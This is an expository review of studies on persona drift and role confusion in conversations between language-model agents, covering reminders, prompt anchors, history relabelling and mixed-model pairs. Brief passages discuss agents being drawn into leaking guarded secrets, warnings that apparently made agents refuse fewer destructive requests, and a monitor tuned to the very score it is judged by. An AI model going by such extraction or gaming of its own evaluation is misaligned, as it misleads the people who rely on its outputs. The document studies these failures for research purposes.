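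Newer models that converse by voice still have trouble with roles. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) paired speech models in scenes such as a doctor's examination of a patient. When two copies of one model, PersonaPlex, talked to each other, it never took up its role in more than half of the runs. When it did, it usually stayed in role, drifting off within a minute only 15.8% of the time. Another model, Raon, took up its role within about ten seconds but drifted off in more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself. A reminder halfway through may help Raon, but PersonaPlex would need help earlier.

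## The Berlin reminder experiment: repeating the role during the conversation

A reminder can help only if it reaches the agent in time and doesn't appear in the messages the agent's partner reads. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues, most of them at the Zuse Institute Berlin, compared several kinds of reminders for agents playing students with ADHD. ADHD suits this test because its symptoms, such as losing track of the topic or interrupting, show up in conversation.

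### A message that disappears

In each conversation, a student agent told a friend about its school day. Its persona, about 160 words long, described either an intense student who "frequently" struggled to pay attention or a moderate one who "sometimes" did. The friend was neutral, asking short, open questions and telling no stories of its own.

Four models played the student: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek also played the friend. With two strengths of persona, six conditions and 25 runs of each combination, there were 1,200 conversations. Each had 28 messages, half of them from the student.

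Two pipelines ran alongside the conversation. In the measuring pipeline, the four model judges scored the student's symptoms (out of 54) after every four messages, which gave seven checkpoints. The correcting pipeline determined whether the student got a reminder and what it contained. Because the pipelines were separate, the researchers could score every conversation the same way, with or without reminders.

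The correcting pipeline could send one of three texts. Re-injection repeated the whole persona. The short reminder had two sentences, beginning "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt." The third text was a specific instruction written by another model, which acted as a monitor. The monitor read the persona, the last four messages, and a table comparing the student's current score on each symptom with the score at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences about whatever had drifted from the persona. If the student had started describing its homework in a calm, orderly way, the monitor might tell it to lose track of its story and mention a worksheet it never finished.

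The program sent the student each of the three texts as a temporary user message that began with "System:". It removed the message after the student wrote one reply, so the friend never saw it. Unlike the Salesforce agents' messages, the student's past messages contained no reminder for it to copy.

On the fixed schedule, a reminder arrived after messages 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, the program could send one at any checkpoint from message 8 to message 24, but only if the student's score had moved far enough from its first score. The researchers set this threshold from the normal spread of first scores in conversations without reminders, which gave 4.31 points for the intense persona and 4.36 for the moderate one. An intense student that began with a score of 27 would get a reminder if it later scored 22 or 32, since exaggerating the symptoms also counted as drift.

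### What the reminders changed

| Condition | Reminders (median) | First score | Last score | Points lost per checkpoint after message 8 | Slower than no reminder by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Re-injection, fixed | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
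| Re-injection, adaptive | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the part of the conversation after message 8, because no reminder could arrive earlier. Students without reminders lost about 20 points in the whole conversation and about 12 of those over the five intervals after message 8 (5 × 2.39), so they had already lost about 8 before any reminder could arrive.

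Over the whole conversation, specific instructions reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, a cut of 61% rather than 87%. Most of the remaining loss came in the first eight messages. A reminder after message 4 might have prevented some of it, but the experiment didn't include one. Some of the early loss may be due to fewer occasions to show symptoms rather than to drift.

### One reply at a time

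The fixed schedule shows how briefly these reminders worked. Each checkpoint covered two of the student's replies, and after a reminder, only the first was written with the reminder in view. Reminders therefore directly affected checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, but not 4 or 6.

With re-injection, scores rose from the previous checkpoint by an average of 0.82 points at checkpoints that followed a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 at the others. With the short reminder, they fell by 0.55 at checkpoints that followed a reminder and by 4.77 at the others. The 5.19 and 4.77 figures include the steep drop at the start, so they overstate how quickly the reminders' effect faded. But re-injection on the fixed schedule beat no reminder by a statistically significant margin only at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, which suggests that most of the benefit was gone within a reply or two.

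This pattern also inflates the last scores in the table, because the fixed schedule included a reminder just before the final checkpoint. In a follow-up, Leins and colleagues sent five fixed reminders instead of three. At checkpoint 6, which came just after a reminder only on the five-reminder schedule, re-injection scored 4.59 points higher than on the original schedule. At checkpoint 7, which came just after a reminder on both schedules, the difference was about 0.3 points. The most recent reminder seems to have mattered much more than the number of earlier ones.

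A designer who removes each reminder after use should therefore probably send one before nearly every reply that matters. For a buyer agent, that includes any reply that accepts or rejects a price.

### When to remind and what to write

Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage. With the same text, students on the adaptive schedule lost 0.11 fewer points per checkpoint than students on the fixed one (95% confidence interval: 0.08 more to 0.29 fewer). Even at 0.29 fewer, the difference would total only about 1.5 points over the last five intervals.

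The adaptive schedule didn't reduce the number of reminders either. The average student without reminders had lost about 8 points by the second checkpoint, nearly twice the threshold, so the program often sent reminders as soon as it could. This was a poor test of whether well-timed reminders help, because the adaptive schedule mostly sent more of them. A higher threshold would be more selective, but it would also let the student drift further before the program corrected it.

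The adaptive schedule also requires a lot of scoring, while a fixed schedule requires none. Four judges each fill in a questionnaire at six checkpoints, which makes 24 questionnaires for 14 student replies. One judge would probably be enough, since a single judge's scores were already reliable.

The text of the reminder made more difference than its timing. Re-injection beat the short reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint, or about 1.4 points over the last five intervals. The advantage was about the same size for both strengths of persona, though it was not statistically significant for either alone. For the moderate student, the short reminder didn't clearly beat no reminder. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough to bring back a striking character but not a subtle one.

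That might apply to voice in general. "Remember your persona" could be enough to restore a pirate's voice, but a buyer meant to be only a little blunter than its partner may need the description repeated.

Specific instructions may also backfire if they describe the mistake too vividly. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a company's tool for coding agents that compares each request with lists of good and bad habits. When a request resembles a bad habit, the tool warns the agent and quotes the habit. Across six models and 120 pairs of answers, the warnings made no significant difference overall. They helped agents resist invented claims about earlier agreements, but that result would not be significant after correcting for the four measures tested. Agents with the warnings refused slightly fewer destructive requests, though the difference was not significant. Wang suspects that quoting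 a destructive command made it seem more acceptable. The Berlin monitor, by contrast, told the student what to do next.

### Correcting towards the test

The specific instructions had an advantage that makes the 87% hard to interpret, because the monitor saw the same 18 symptom ratings that the researchers used to score the result. If the judges had stopped noticing restlessness, the monitor could tell the student to show some, and the judges would find it at the next checkpoint. The score would recover even if the student mentioned its tapping foot in a way no real student would.

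The target was also the student's first score, not the level that fit its persona. If a model began by overacting, the monitor would prompt it to keep overacting. In a fairer test, people who had never seen the questionnaire would judge whether the student still seemed like the same person.

This condition changed several things at once. The student got an instruction that fitted the moment, a second model had read the conversation closely, and the text was new each time. The experiment didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so the effect of their content can't be separated from the effect of their timing. It also didn't isolate the effect of reminder frequency, since the adaptive conditions sent different numbers of reminders and the denser fixed schedules came from separate runs.

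The same four models played the students and judged them, and the experiment covered only one type of persona in one setting. The friendly listener never tried to draw the student into another role, as a hotel agent might with a buyer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about keeping up a character's behaviour and manner than about keeping to an assigned job. A conversation can also be full of symptoms without convincingly portraying someone with ADHD.

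### The ContextEcho anchor and its placebo

Leins and colleagues compared their reminders with each other and with no reminder, so part of the benefit could have come from simply interrupting the conversation. *ContextEcho*, first published in May 2026 and since revised, tested that possibility with a placebo.

That study used the coding assistant's own persona, a helper that normally says it has no personal tastes. At different points in a long coding session, the researchers asked it unrelated questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", which they did not add to the session's history. A model judge scored each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

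The reminder, which the researchers call an anchor, was about 78 tokens long and consisted of two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. The first message told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second gave an example of answering with a single bare command. The placebo had the same four-message structure but no persona content. It asked for bare unit conversions and gave the example of converting two kilometres to "2000".

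The researchers then tested formats that neither text had demonstrated, such as a table with exact column names. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the format in 82.1% of answers with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo. The difference between the anchor and the placebo was well within the margin of error. Nearly all the failures were correct answers with unwanted code markers around them. A short, tidy exchange on any topic seems to have been enough to get the model to follow formats again.

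The anchor's benefit also faded, from a 12.9-point gain in compliance right after insertion to a 3.3-point gain about 100 messages later. The placebo's gain had disappeared by then.

On the questions about persona, the content of the inserted exchange did matter. The average score was 1.54 with no insertion, 2.00 with the unit-conversion placebo and 2.91 with the anchor. So about a third of the anchor's gain came from inserting any tidy exchange, and the rest came from the anchor's content.

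But the anchor practically supplied the answers. It described the model as having no aesthetic preferences, and the questions were about the model's favourite language and the code it found most beautiful. The Berlin monitor had a similar problem, since it also had information about what the judges would look for. The anchor's elaborate form was also unnecessary, as stating its instructions once before the session and again just before the question scored 2.99.

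The anchor's two halves, an identity message and an example, had different effects. In an earlier test, the identity message alone restored the assistant-like answers, but the model then followed a one-command format only about 30% of the time. The example alone raised that rate to about 95% but did not affect the persona answers. Reminders may mainly fix the behavior they mention, in which case reminding a buyer agent whose money it is spending would do little to keep its voice blunt.

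The reminder's position also mattered somewhat. On four Claude models, similar identity content scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher in a user message near the question than in the system prompt. This supports placing reminders next to the reply they are meant to affect, as in the Berlin experiment.

Unlike the Berlin reminders, the anchor stayed in the history, and the persona answers were still near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. Leaving a reminder in place may make its effect last longer. But those answers were self-descriptions, which the earlier ADHD experiments showed can stay steady while behaviour fades. Rerunning the Berlin experiment with half the reminders left in the student's private history would show more clearly whether leaving them in place helps.

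Some newer models may hardly need this kind of reminder. In a September 2026 extension of *ContextEcho*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower after real coding sessions than after meaningless filler of the same length, while GPT-6 scored about the same after both. A designer should check how much a model drifts before building anything to correct it.

### Reminding an agent of its goal

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested reminders that are closer to a role. Models played customers who wanted to exchange a purchase or change a flight, and a service agent tried to help them. At the fourth and seventh turns, the program restated the customer's goal.

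The researchers measured drift by comparing the customer model with GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation history. For each possible next token y, the customer model gives a probability q(y) and GPT-4.1 gives p(y). The Kullback–Leibler divergence combines the differences:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

D is 0 if the two models make identical predictions. If only "yes" and "no" were possible, and the customer model gave each 50% while GPT-4.1 gave "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, D would be 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

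| Customer's model | Average divergence without → with reminders | Judge's score out of 5 without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the judge's scores rose by 16% to 27%. The scores are more useful, because a customer could pursue its goal well in words GPT-4.1 would never use. But the judge considered the customer's goal, its profile and whether each message fitted the conversation, so its scores still combine role and voice. Even with reminders, the customers averaged less than 3.5 out of 5.

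Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They fitted a straight line relating the change in divergence from one turn to the next to its current level:

change in D = a + bD

The change is zero when D = −a/b, which is taken to be the level where drift settles. Reminders lowered this estimate from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. These levels appear to come from a separate rewriting task, so they don't match the averages in the table.

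The fitted lines are weak evidence for a force that pulls drift back. If D varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Most of the fitted values are close to −1. With reminders, the 8B model's b was −2.44, which taken literally means the swings grow larger every turn. The rewriting task also had only eight turns, too few to tell whether drift had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

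In the Berlin experiment, students without reminders were still losing symptoms at message 28. Leins and colleagues point out that a service agent's questions may keep reminding a customer of its goal, while their friendly listener never mentioned the persona. If so, agents doing a structured task may need fewer reminders than agents playing characters in open conversation.

### Changing the model instead

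A designer who controls the model can also change how it reads its instructions or train it to stay in character.

Split-softmax is the method with which Li and colleagues forced attention back towards the system prompt in 2024. If the model gives the system prompt a share π of its attention, the method changes that share to

π′ = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

and shrinks the attention on everything else so that the total is still 1. With k = 1 nothing changes. With k = 0.5, a system prompt that had 9% of the attention gets 30%, because √0.09 = 0.3.

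The researchers compared split-softmax with an early form of re-injection, which repeated the system prompt before randomly chosen messages from the partner. The repeated text was visible to the agent but not to its partner. When both methods were set to reduce accuracy on a general-knowledge test by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. Repetition used up much of the context, which was a bigger problem for Llama 2 than for current models with longer contexts.

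Training can teach a model to keep its persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and chat partners. Their prompts already included reminders, and they regenerated a message when an agent forgot its role, but inconsistencies remained. For instance, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few kind words from a therapist.

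A model judge compared each message r with the persona P and gave it 1 if they were consistent and 0 if not. Over T messages, the consistency score is the average:

consistency = (J(P, r₁) + … + J(P, r_T)) / T

Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of message that scored highly. Consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The untrained model had scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 in the researchers' earlier tests, so these gains would bring the scores to about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The trained model also stayed consistent in longer conversations, without a monitor or reminders during use.

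Like the Berlin monitor, the training aimed to improve the same kind of score that the researchers then reported. Human ratings also supported the improvement, but they covered only ten conversations from the trained models. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also penalise reasonable changes.

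## SPASM: showing each agent the history from its own side

A designer who can't retrain a model can still change how the program presents the conversation to it. In April 2026, Luo and Laban tested one such change, egocentric context projection, in SPASM (Stable Persona-driven Agent Simulation for Multi-turn dialogue generation), a system they used to produce 45,000 artificial conversations. In each conversation, a client agent plays a person with a problem with, for example, taxes or a relationship, and a responder agent discusses it with them. The technique changes only the speaker labels in the history.

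### One record, two views

The program stores each message as a pair (s, c), where s is a neutral name for the speaker (C for the client, R for the responder) and c is the text. After t messages, the record is:

H = (s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂), …, (s_t, c_t)

Before agent i writes, the program replaces each name with a label that depends on who is reading:

φᵢ(s) = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER otherwise

view of agent i = (φᵢ(s₁), c₁), …, (φᵢ(s_t), c_t)

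The words and their order stay the same. Because the rule is fixed, relabelling needs no extra call to a model.

For comparison, Luo and Laban used a concatenated history, in which the labels don't change with the reader. They print a conversation that went wrong this way. The client's persona was someone stressed about money, and the first four messages would carry these labels:

| Message | Shared record | Client's view | Responder's view | Concatenated history |
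|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what the client would like to talk about | R | PARTNER | SELF | assistant |
| 2. Feels overwhelmed by financial planning | C | SELF | PARTNER | user |
| 3. Suggests starting with goals and monthly savings | R | PARTNER | SELF | assistant |
| 4. Suggests making a budget | C | SELF | PARTNER | user |

The last column is an inference, because Luo and Laban call the concatenated history "standard role-labeled" without listing the labels. They do explain that the labels don't match the client's point of view, and the prompt for another part of SPASM refers to the client as the user.

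A program would normally pass SELF to the model as "assistant" and PARTNER as "user", so the concatenated history is correct for the responder but backwards for the client. When the client wrote message 4, the only messages labelled as its own were a greeting and a piece of advice, both from the responder. The client continued with more advice, asking, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten messages later it told the responder, "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it.

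### Can a label change a role?

Luo and Laban offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and an experiment from October 2026 supports it by showing that a label alone can change a model's role. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set up a number-guessing game in which the writer of one message announced that they would choose the number. The same message was labelled as either the model's own or the user's. Several models invited a guess when the message was labelled as their own and made a guess when it was labelled as the user's. Editing the internal signals that marked a message as the model's own could also change its role.

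However, only 13 of the 25 open-weight models in the main test clearly marked their own messages internally, and only seven could reliably recognise those messages when asked who wrote them. Relabelling may therefore help some models more than others. A model might still respond to a label it can't report, and the researchers tested only short exchanges. GPT-4o-mini, which improved most in SPASM, is a closed model and wasn't in the study.

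### What relabelling changed

Luo and Laban measured persona drift with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, each talking to another copy of itself. For each model they used 50 personas, with three conversations per persona and at most 20 messages per conversation. They tested both kinds of history with the same personas, prompts and model settings.

They also compared echoing across all nine pairings of the three models. With the concatenated history, human annotators found echoing in 82% of conversations when GPT-4o-mini talked to itself, the highest rate of any pairing. The lowest was 9%. With the relabelled history, the rate was 0% in all nine pairings.

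The reductions in drift, measured by the client's answers to probe questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation, were much smaller. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and a negative value here means less drift with relabelling:

| Model talking to itself | Concerns | Emotion | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
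| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.11 |

If drift scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.75 means that about 77% of the relabelled conversations drifted less than the average concatenated one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%, and a d of −0.05 raises it only to 52%. The −0.05 difference, for DeepSeek's motivation, was the smallest and was not statistically significant.

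Echoing probably fell further because the two measures capture different things. A conversation counts as echoing if the client gives advice in even one message, but that client may still describe its worries accurately when asked.

Neither measure tests whether the agents' voices stay distinct. Each agent still reads everything its partner writes, so relabelling doesn't reduce how much of the partner's phrasing it could pick up.

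### How reliable is the zero?

Luo and Laban describe the human checks inconsistently. In the main text, they say that people labelled every relabelled conversation but only a random 50 concatenated ones per pairing. In the caption to the results table, they say that people checked the conversations the model judge had flagged. Elsewhere, they describe the human labelling as covering everything.

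For the concatenated conversations, the results show that the caption is wrong. In eight of the nine pairings, people found more echoing than the judge did, which would be impossible if they had checked only the conversations it flagged. The human rates are also all whole percentages, as expected if two people each labelled 50 conversations and the researchers averaged their rates.

The caption could be right about the relabelled conversations, in which case people would never have seen any echoing that the judge missed. The judge did miss some in one concatenated pairing, where it flagged two conversations out of 50 while people found an average of six. But even a judge that caught only a third of real cases would have a 98% chance of catching at least one if there were ten (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). Since people confirmed none of its flags in the relabelled conversations, it probably missed at most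 a few cases in any relabelled pairing.

By the judge's verdicts alone, 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations still contained echoing. The rate fell from 76% to 7.2% for GPT-4o-mini talking to itself. It also fell in seven of the other eight pairings and rose from 4% to 7% in the last. The judge's published accuracy figures don't show who was right, because they seem to come from a single pairing. They fit a sample of 50 conversations in which the judge flagged 38 and people confirmed 37 of those, and 38 out of 50 is the 76% reported for GPT-4o-mini with itself.

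The human annotators may also have been more lenient with the relabelled conversations. The labelling tool hid the judge's verdicts, but they loaded each dataset from a file and may have known which kind of history had produced it.

It is also unclear which relabelled conversations the judge read. Luo and Laban write that they ran the same set under both kinds of history, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 or 150 gives 7.2%. If the relabelled conversations came from the main dataset, they had more random wording and could run to 50 messages. Those differences would probably have increased echoing, so they don't explain the improvement.

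None of these problems could plausibly explain a fall from 82% to nearly zero. The larger question is what Luo and Laban compared their method with.

### A repair for mislabelled histories

Many two-agent programs already label the history from each agent's own side, so the concatenated history may just be a mistake that a careful programmer would avoid.

The Salesforce agents apparently had correct labels already, but the customer agents still echoed. Shekkizhar and colleagues never state the labels, but they gave each agent its own private version of the conversation. The code for their failed reminder also finds an agent's own latest message by searching for the label "assistant", and one customer agent seems to have mistaken its negotiating partner for "the user".

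The fall from 82% to 0% shows how much harm a mislabelled history can do, but it doesn't predict any gain for a program whose labels are already correct. A designer can check the labels by printing the exact text each agent receives before it writes. If an agent's own messages appear under its partner's label, fixing that should come before any stronger prompt or reminder, since it takes almost no work.

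The kind of conversation may explain why correct labels were enough in SPASM but not at Salesforce. SPASM's clients wanted to talk through a problem, not buy something. The closest Salesforce setting was the medical consultation, in which GPT-4o and several other models never echoed. SPASM also instructed its responder to be casual, avoid structured advice and not sound "overly supportive", so the client had less assistant-like language to copy. A useful test would keep SPASM's correct labels but have the client and responder negotiate a price.

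Luo and Laban suggest that echoing may also come from models' training as helpful assistants and from a feedback loop in which each agent copies the other's slips. They expect relabelling to weaken the loop but acknowledge that it can't change what a model learned in training. In their conversations, neither cause produced echoing that people could detect once the labels were right, but either might be enough to produce it in a sales negotiation.

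Acting directly on the training cause also has problems. Jeong and colleagues pushed a model's internal activations towards the user's side while it played a struggling mathematics student. At the strongest setting, 57% of the student's messages expressed doubt, compared with 39% without the push and 34% for real students. The push raised the similarity to real students' conversations only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, while adding a written profile of the student to a different prompt raised it from 2.57 to 3.43.

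### Choosing a persona and ending the conversation

SPASM has two other checks. One, the persona validator, runs before a conversation begins. The program draws a persona's age, occupation, city, problem, emotion and manner at random, which can produce implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student seeking advice on a retirement pension. A model checks whether the combination is plausible, and the program draws again if it isn't. Another model call then turns the accepted details into a short description for the client.

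After a set number of turns, a separate model call, the termination detector, starts checking the last few messages to see if the conversation should end. It should end the conversation only if the client's latest message shows closure, such as thanks, and contains no question, and if nobody has recently raised a new concern. In the main dataset, the program also stopped any conversation once each agent had written 25 messages.

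With the detector, the agents don't have to send a code word, as CAMEL's did, but the detector's rule depends on the client still behaving like a client. In the budget conversation, the responder ended up thanking the client for its support. A detector that relies on the client's thanks could let such a conversation continue, and its instructions don't tell it to report that the roles have changed. Luo and Laban's experiments varied only the history, so they don't show how much the detector or the validator contributes.

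### More than two agents

With three or more agents, a single PARTNER label no longer identifies who wrote a message. Luo and Laban propose giving each partner its own label:

labels for agent i = SELF, and PARTNER(j) for every other agent j

In a team with a planner, a coder and a tester, the tester would see its own messages labeled SELF and the others' messages labeled PARTNER(planner) and PARTNER(coder). Labeling everyone else OTHER would be simpler, but the tester could not tell from the label whether a request to skip a test came from the planner, who may have the authority to make it, or from the coder, who probably doesn't.

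Luo and Laban tested neither version. Chat models usually offer only "user" and "assistant" as speaker labels, so the program would have to write each partner's name into the message text. An agent could then start copying those names into its own messages, much as the Salesforce agents copied the heading of their reminder. Leaving names off the agent's own past messages would make that less likely.

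Correct labels also don't change how much of the history each agent wrote. When two agents take turns, each one wrote about half the messages in its history, but in a team of five that speak equally often, each wrote only a fifth.

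## Mixed-model pairs: giving each agent a different model

Correct labels show an agent which messages are its own, but two agents that run on the same model still favour the same phrases and tend to agree in the same way. A simple remedy is to run the buyer on one company's model and the hotel on another's. The two should then sound different from the start, and a slip by one should be less likely to match a habit of the other.

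Giving each agent a different model is more likely to keep their voices distinct than their roles. Developers give their models different styles, but nearly all of them train a model to be a helpful assistant, which is probably why agents playing buyers start acting like hotel clerks. Two different models may therefore sound different but both still act like helpful assistants.

### Nine pairings of three models

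Luo and Laban tried every combination of three models with the mislabelled history. Their human annotators found echoing in these shares of conversations:

| Client's model | GPT-4o-mini responds | DeepSeek-V3.2 responds | Qwen-Plus responds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% | 20% |

The same-model pairs lie on the diagonal, so the two averages are:

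same-model pairs = (82 + 41 + 19) / 3 ≈ 47%

mixed pairs = (63 + 57 + 12 + 24 + 9 + 33) / 6 = 33%

Mixed pairs echoed 14 points less than same-model pairs. Each model played the client in one same-model pair and two mixed ones, so the gap doesn't come from better clients in the mixed group. With about 50 conversations per pairing, the margin of error on the gap is about eight points, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise.

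Mixing models reduced echoing for only two of the three client models. With a different model as partner, echoing fell from 82% to an average of 60% for GPT-4o-mini clients and from 41% to 18% for DeepSeek clients, but rose from 19% to 21% for Qwen clients. The client's model mattered far more than whether the two models matched. In a standard breakdown of the variation among the nine echoing rates, the client's model accounts for 79%, the responder's model for 6% and the match for 8%.

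When GPT-4o-mini plays both client and responder, the echoing rate is 82%. Replacing the responder with another model lowers the rate to 63% or 57%, depending on the model, while replacing the client lowers it to 12% or 9%. Both changes produce a mixed pair, so most of the improvement from replacing the client must come from removing the model that echoed.

Three models are a very small sample, and a single rate from 50 conversations can be off by as much as 14 percentage points. Also, once correct labels had eliminated the echoing, mixing models could not reduce it further.

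### Role depends mostly on the agent's own model

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* used the same three-by-three design with speech models, and a judge scored how well each model kept its role on a scale from 0 to 1. When the partner played along, the models averaged 0.59 when paired with a copy of themselves and 0.61 when paired with a different model. Which model was being scored explained 78% of the variation in scores.

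In a harder version, the partner was told to keep changing the subject. The averages were 0.51 with a copy and 0.60 with a different model, and all three models did better in mixed pairs. The study doesn't explain why. Even here, an agent's own model explained 96% of the variation, so a designer would gain more by choosing a reliable model than by pairing it with a different one.

Another test is closer to a negotiation. One agent guarded a secret, such as which cottage a guest was staying in, while its partner tried to get it. Defenders leaked the secret in 38% of conversations, whether the partner was a copy or a different model. But the rate sometimes depended heavily on which model the partner was. Raon leaked in 39% of conversations against a copy, 41% against MiniCPM-o and 63% against PersonaPlex. A buyer agent with a private price limit might be just as exposed to some sellers, and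 its designer usually can't choose the seller's model.

The same pattern appears in a small programming study. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) had a designer agent and a programmer agent write a game about Fibonacci numbers in C. They tried 12 pairs of open models and let each pair exchange up to 10,000 rounds of messages. They prompted the designer to give design suggestions and the programmer to write code with no explanations.

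The researchers judged from the transcripts that the agents kept their roles in three of the five same-model pairs and three of the seven mixed pairs. One pair of each kind swapped roles, and in the rest both agents did a bit of everything. Basu and colleagues conclude that two copies of a model can stay in different roles if their prompts are distinct. The results show that two copies can do this, but not that the prompts were responsible, because every pair received the same two prompts.

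Sorting the pairs by model gives a much bigger difference. Only one of the six pairs with DeepSeek-R1 on either side kept its roles, compared with five of the six without it. Twelve pairs on a single task can't settle the matter, and some of the labels are doubtful. The one DeepSeek-R1 pair labeled as keeping its roles, with Gemma 3 as designer, spent 9,730 rounds repeating itself, and for long stretches the programmer copied the designer word for word, so the two were hardly doing different jobs.

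### How far one voice moves towards the other

Voice depends more on the partner. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns (a turn seems to be one message from each agent). The opposing sides were either two copies of one model, in self-play, or two different models, in mixed debates.

The researchers converted each message into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences reflected the model more than the topic. In self-play, each model tended to end up in its own region, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku, for example, drifted into commenting on the conversation itself, while Gemini and GPT-4o mini drifted into praise.

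To see whether a mixed debate brought two models together, the researchers compared their last messages with the ones they wrote in self-play:

contraction = 1 − (distance apart after a mixed debate / distance apart after self-play)

Across 17 pairs, the distance between two models' endings was on average 23.6% smaller when they talked to each other than in self-play, so about three-quarters of the distance remained. This is the best evidence that mixing models helps keep voices distinct, though the vectors used to measure distance also capture content and opinion.

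Individual pairs varied widely around the average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, lost 68% of the distance between them, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, from different companies, lost 53%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee distinct voices.

Ko and Geiping also measured which model moved. If a and b are the two models' self-play endings and m is the first model's ending in the mixed debate, its pull towards the partner is:

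pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A pull of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way to where the partner usually ends. With a = (0, 0), b = (10, 0) and m = (3, 4), the pull is 30/100 = 0.3. The 4 is sideways movement, which does not affect the pull. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, although GPT-4.1 nano appeared in only one pair.

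These figures probably overstate the partner's influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, its next debate would probably end closer to that region, whichever model it was paired with, and the formula would count the difference as pull. Ko and Geiping subtracted this chance variation from the sideways movement but not from the pull. Contraction doesn't have this problem, because chance affects both distances equally.

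Claude Haiku also influenced what its partners wrote. A judge scored each message from 0 to 1 for how much of it was commentary on the conversation, and the other models scored 0.15 higher on average with Claude than with copies of themselves. In a debate on banning phones in schools, Claude asked whether the two had "stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the insight and began analysing the discussion too. In another mixed debate, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite spent their last messages calling each other inspiring. They came from different developers but shared this habit, and each encouraged it in the other.

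An agent can start to write like its partner without changing its position. Grok's messages became more like its partners', but its stance stayed extreme. Gemini, GPT and Qwen drifted towards neutral whichever side they had been arguing. This drift may not be a failure to stay in role, because the prompt gave each agent a belief but no instruction to keep it.

The responder's model also affected how recognisable a persona was in Luo and Laban's main dataset. A program matched a GPT-4o-mini client's conversation to another by the same persona 96% of the time when the responder was also GPT-4o-mini, but only 50% of the time when it was DeepSeek. DeepSeek clients were slightly easier to recognise when the responder was GPT-4o-mini (99%) than when it was also DeepSeek (92%). Every client's conversations were most alike when GPT-4o-mini responded, whether or not the client ran on it too. The simpler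 explanation, that GPT-4o-mini responders keep each persona's conversations more alike, therefore fits the figures better than Luo and Laban's conclusion that same-model pairs do.

### Different models can get stuck together

Two separately trained models can still end up writing the same sentence. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) paired Mistral Nemo Base 2407 with Llama 2 13B for 50 conversations of 25 turns, with one message from each model per turn. The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One began with a sentence about train stations at night and ended in a list of errands that repeated the words "I like to go to the local", first with a pharmacy, then a post office, a library and a bank.

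This was an extreme case. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and neither had a role or a system prompt. Each apparently received only its partner's latest message, of at most 50 tokens, so a repeated phrase could quickly fill its whole input. Maiti and colleagues didn't pair either model with a copy of itself, so the experiment can't show whether mixing models delayed the repetition.

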